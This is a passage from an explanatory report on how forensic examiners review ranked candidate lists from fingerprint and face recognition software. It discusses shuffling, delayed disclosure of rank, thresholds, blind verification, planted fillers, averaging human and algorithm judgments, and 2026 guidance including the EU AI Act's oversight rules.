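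The risk is greater if examiners are much less careful with later candidates. Suppose they recognise 80% of the mates listed first and 40% of those listed later. With ranked lists, they would find 204 of the 270 mates. With shuffled lists, they would find about 113 if their attention still dropped after the first candidate. To match the ranked lists, they would have to recognise 76% of mates at every position. Shuffling therefore makes sense only if examiners neglect the lower candidates because they trust the ranking, and nobody has established this.

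The case for shuffling to prevent false identifications is also uncertain. Suppose seeing "rank 1" doubles the chance that an examiner accepts a non-mate, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Removing the rank would then prevent less than one false identification across the 760 lists with a non-mate on top. The benefit could be several times larger, because the non-mates at rank 1 are the closest lookalikes and examiners accept those more often. A false identification can also do far more harm than a missed one, so a laboratory could reasonably accept substantial drawbacks to prevent it.

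Dror and Wertheim thought it premature to recommend shuffling, or any other practice, based on their study alone. The study examined whether the ranking affects examiners, but not whether the ranking is accurate enough to help them decide correctly or faster despite any bias.

### Using the rank after the decision

Hiding the rank also discards useful information. On a shuffled list, each candidate in the invented laboratory has about a 1.35% chance of being the mate. If an examiner then finds visual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the chance rises to 93%. With the same evidence, an examiner who knows the rank would put the chance at 99.7% for the candidate at rank 1 and 61% for a candidate lower down. So the examiner with the shuffled list would be too doubtful about the top candidate and too confident about the others.

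Revealing the rank after the examiner has recorded a conclusion avoids this. In the earlier example, nearly all the false identifications were below rank 1, so the laboratory could give those low-ranked identifications an extra check. In practice, more of the false identifications would be at rank 1, where the closest lookalikes are, but a low rank would still be a good reason to recheck an identification.

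Delayed disclosure also keeps the examiner's visual evidence separate from the search result, so a court is less likely to count the ranking twice. It could also draw attention to warnings like those in the Williams case. If Coulson had recorded her choice and then had to explain why that candidate was missing from the other algorithm's list, she might have reconsidered.

The London study by Mueller and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Volunteers rated each pair before and after seeing the algorithm's answer, but no group saw the answer from the start, so the study can't show whether recording a decision first made any difference. Professionals might also be reluctant to reverse a decision already on file.

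### Shorter lists and thresholds

An agency can reduce the number of lookalikes an examiner sees by shortening the list or setting a score threshold. In a face search example from slides by Grother of NIST, the mate (the photograph of the right person) scores 3.142 and the next of eight candidates scores 2.998, so a reviewer with a threshold of 3.0 sees only the mate. But a slightly worse photograph of the right person could also score below 3.0, and the reviewer would not see it.

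With good software, modestly shortening the candidate list loses few mates. In the Innovatrics searches of the difficult Nail to Nail prints, 32 of the 1,783 mates on lists of 100 were below rank 10. Cutting the lists to 10 would lose 1.8% of these mates and remove 90% of the comparisons. The invented laboratory would lose about 16 of its 270 mates by cutting its lists from 20 to 10, assuming the lower-ranked mates are spread evenly. To make this decision well, agencies would need to know the ranks of their own past hits, but those hits leave out the mates that examiners missed.

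A score threshold would remove more candidates. In the earlier example, 220 mates and 8 non-mates at rank 1 scored above it. If no lower-ranked candidate reaches it, examiners would compare just 228 candidates but could no longer find 50 of the 270 mates. Because nearly all the remaining candidates would be mates, examiners would learn that anyone on the list is probably the source. Hiding the score would then achieve little, because they would know that every listed candidate had scored highly.

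Dvornychenko and Quinn expected a common score to help laboratories shorten their lists. Without one, a laboratory has to set a new threshold whenever it changes its software, ideally using prints from its own casework.

### Second reviewers and planted faces

A second reviewer can catch a false identification only if they are willing to disagree, which is easier when they don't know what the first reviewer decided. But if both see the same ranked list, the ranking could sway them toward the same candidate. The second reviewer therefore needs either to be unaware of both the rank and the first reviewer's conclusion, or to see several candidates without knowing which one the first reviewer chose.

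In a position paper on police face searches, the vendor IDEMIA (2025) reproduces a procedure from the World Economic Forum. When a facial expert reports a possible match, two others review it blind, and detectives hear of a positive result only if all three agree. If the first expert finds no possible match, another repeats the whole search.

Requiring experts to agree makes false leads rarer and missed mates more common. Suppose each expert would recognise 80% of mates and accept 20% of very close lookalikes, and that they err independently. If any disagreement ends the search, detectives would receive the right person's name in about 61% of searches with a mate, compared with 80% if one expert decided alone. They would receive the lookalike's name in about 1.4% of searches instead of 20%. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, so the protection against false leads would be weaker.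 In the Chinese fingerprint test, for example, many agencies made the same error on one pair of lookalikes.

A witness who picks a known-innocent filler from a police line-up has obviously made a mistake, but every face on a candidate list belongs to a possible suspect, so a wrong choice looks like a lead. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. If a reviewer chose one of them, the agency could discard the choice. It could also learn how often its reviewers err.

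The agency could also estimate the errors it doesn't see. If it adds 5 such faces to each list of 10 innocent candidates, and reviewers pick a planted face in 40 of 1,000 searches, they have probably picked the wrong real candidate about 80 times. This works only if the planted faces resemble the probe image as closely as the others do. With the largest database, students in the experiment by Argueta and colleagues chose the software's rank-1 non-mate far more often than the average filler, which was less similar to the probe. An agency that used such fillers would underestimate how often reviewers wrongly pick its top candidates.

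### Averaging separate judgments

An agency could also use the algorithm's score without showing it to the examiner. The examiner rates how likely two images are to show the same person, the software scores the same pair, and a computer averages the two numbers. The examiner's rating is then independent of the score.

The early evidence comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). In this study, 57 forensic facial examiners and several comparison groups rated 20 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. The examiners had three months to finish, which is much closer to casework than the few seconds per face in some other tests. Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 scored the same pairs, and the researchers rescaled those scores to match the human ratings before averaging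 the two.

They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.93 for the examiners, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. When the researchers averaged each examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the median rose to 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners. Averaging with the 2015 algorithm, which was about as accurate as students, did not improve the examiners' accuracy.

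Averaging can also make the result worse. In Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, the benefit depended on how close the person and the algorithm were in accuracy. A simple model shows why. Suppose two judges with sensitivities $d_1$ and $d_2$, where $d_1$ is the larger, give ratings with equal spread and make independent errors. The sensitivity of their average is

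$$d_{\text{average}} = \frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is greater than $d_1$ only if $d_2$ is more than about 41% of it. A weaker partner brings in more noise than information.

The 2025 paper reanalysed the 2018 test and an earlier one with 84 pairs and 73 people. On the 84 pairs, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.947, and averaging in a person's ratings improved on it if that person's own AUC was at least about 0.855. The simple model, with normally distributed ratings, predicts a threshold of about 0.75. People and algorithms probably err on some of the same faces, which leaves less for averaging to correct, and a correlation of about 0.4 between their errors would account for the gap. On the 20 pairs from 2018, the threshold was 0.77, close to the 0.76 that the model predicts for that algorithm, although 20 pairs are too few to estimate it precisely.

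Averaging each person's judgments with the algorithm's on the 84 pairs gave a mean AUC of 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone. Averaging only for people above an accuracy cut-off, and using the algorithm alone for the rest, gave 0.969. This small gain probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the same people and pairs to choose the cut-off and to measure the result. An agency would have to choose its cut-off in advance, from tests of its own staff.

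People who see the algorithm's answer before deciding don't usually achieve these gains. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), as in the work of Carragher and colleagues, the average participant did worse with the system's help than the system did alone. Averaging separate judgments means nobody has to decide when to overrule the software.

The value of combining human and algorithm judgments will probably shrink as algorithms improve, since fewer people will be close enough to them in accuracy to help. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, the algorithm was right on all 160 pairs, so nobody could have improved on it. People are more likely to help with poor images, where algorithms still make mistakes. Another reason to combine different kinds of judge is that research in other fields has found that groups benefit most when their members make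 decisions in different ways. The fusion analysis in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* therefore built groups of two or three from super-recognizers, forensic examiners and algorithms.

None of these studies used fingerprints or candidate lists. Averaging may work less well on a list because the software selected every candidate for its high score, so the score separates mates from non-mates less well than it does among ordinary pairs. A score from a different developer's algorithm might add more. White and colleagues recommended combining judgments in their 2021 evidence to the UK Parliament. They also called for agencies to test their staff and software together, on images from their own casework.

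### Guidance and law in late 2026

Standards bodies and governments mostly tell agencies to consider how results are displayed, without recommending a particular display. OSAC's 2026 recommendations for fingerprint laboratories take this approach, and the US Department of Justice takes a similar one on face recognition. The department tells law enforcement agencies to limit automation and confirmation bias through their policies and system settings, for example by "carefully considering the benefits and risks" of showing similarity scores.

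The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for people who compare faces, accepted public comments on a draft until May 8, 2026. A handout for lawyers from Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service, mentions the draft and advises them to ask whether a second reviewer verified the match blind and whether the database held other images of the candidate. The second question would have been useful to the lawyers for Robert Williams, whose current licence photograph was missing from both lists.

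NIST's list of OSAC standards for faces includes a proposed guide to the minimum documentation for a face comparison. Delayed disclosure works only if these records include the examiner's first conclusion. A 2015 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Information technology — Biometrics — Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications*, addresses the wider problem, with sections on examiners' bias, their workload, their perception of the system's accuracy and the effect of automated systems on human performance.

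Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, which includes police searches of face databases, it also bars users from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt the police from the two-person rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. As of October 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The article does not mention ranked lists or similarity scores, so a police force could satisfy the two-person rule while showing both reviewers the same list in the same order.
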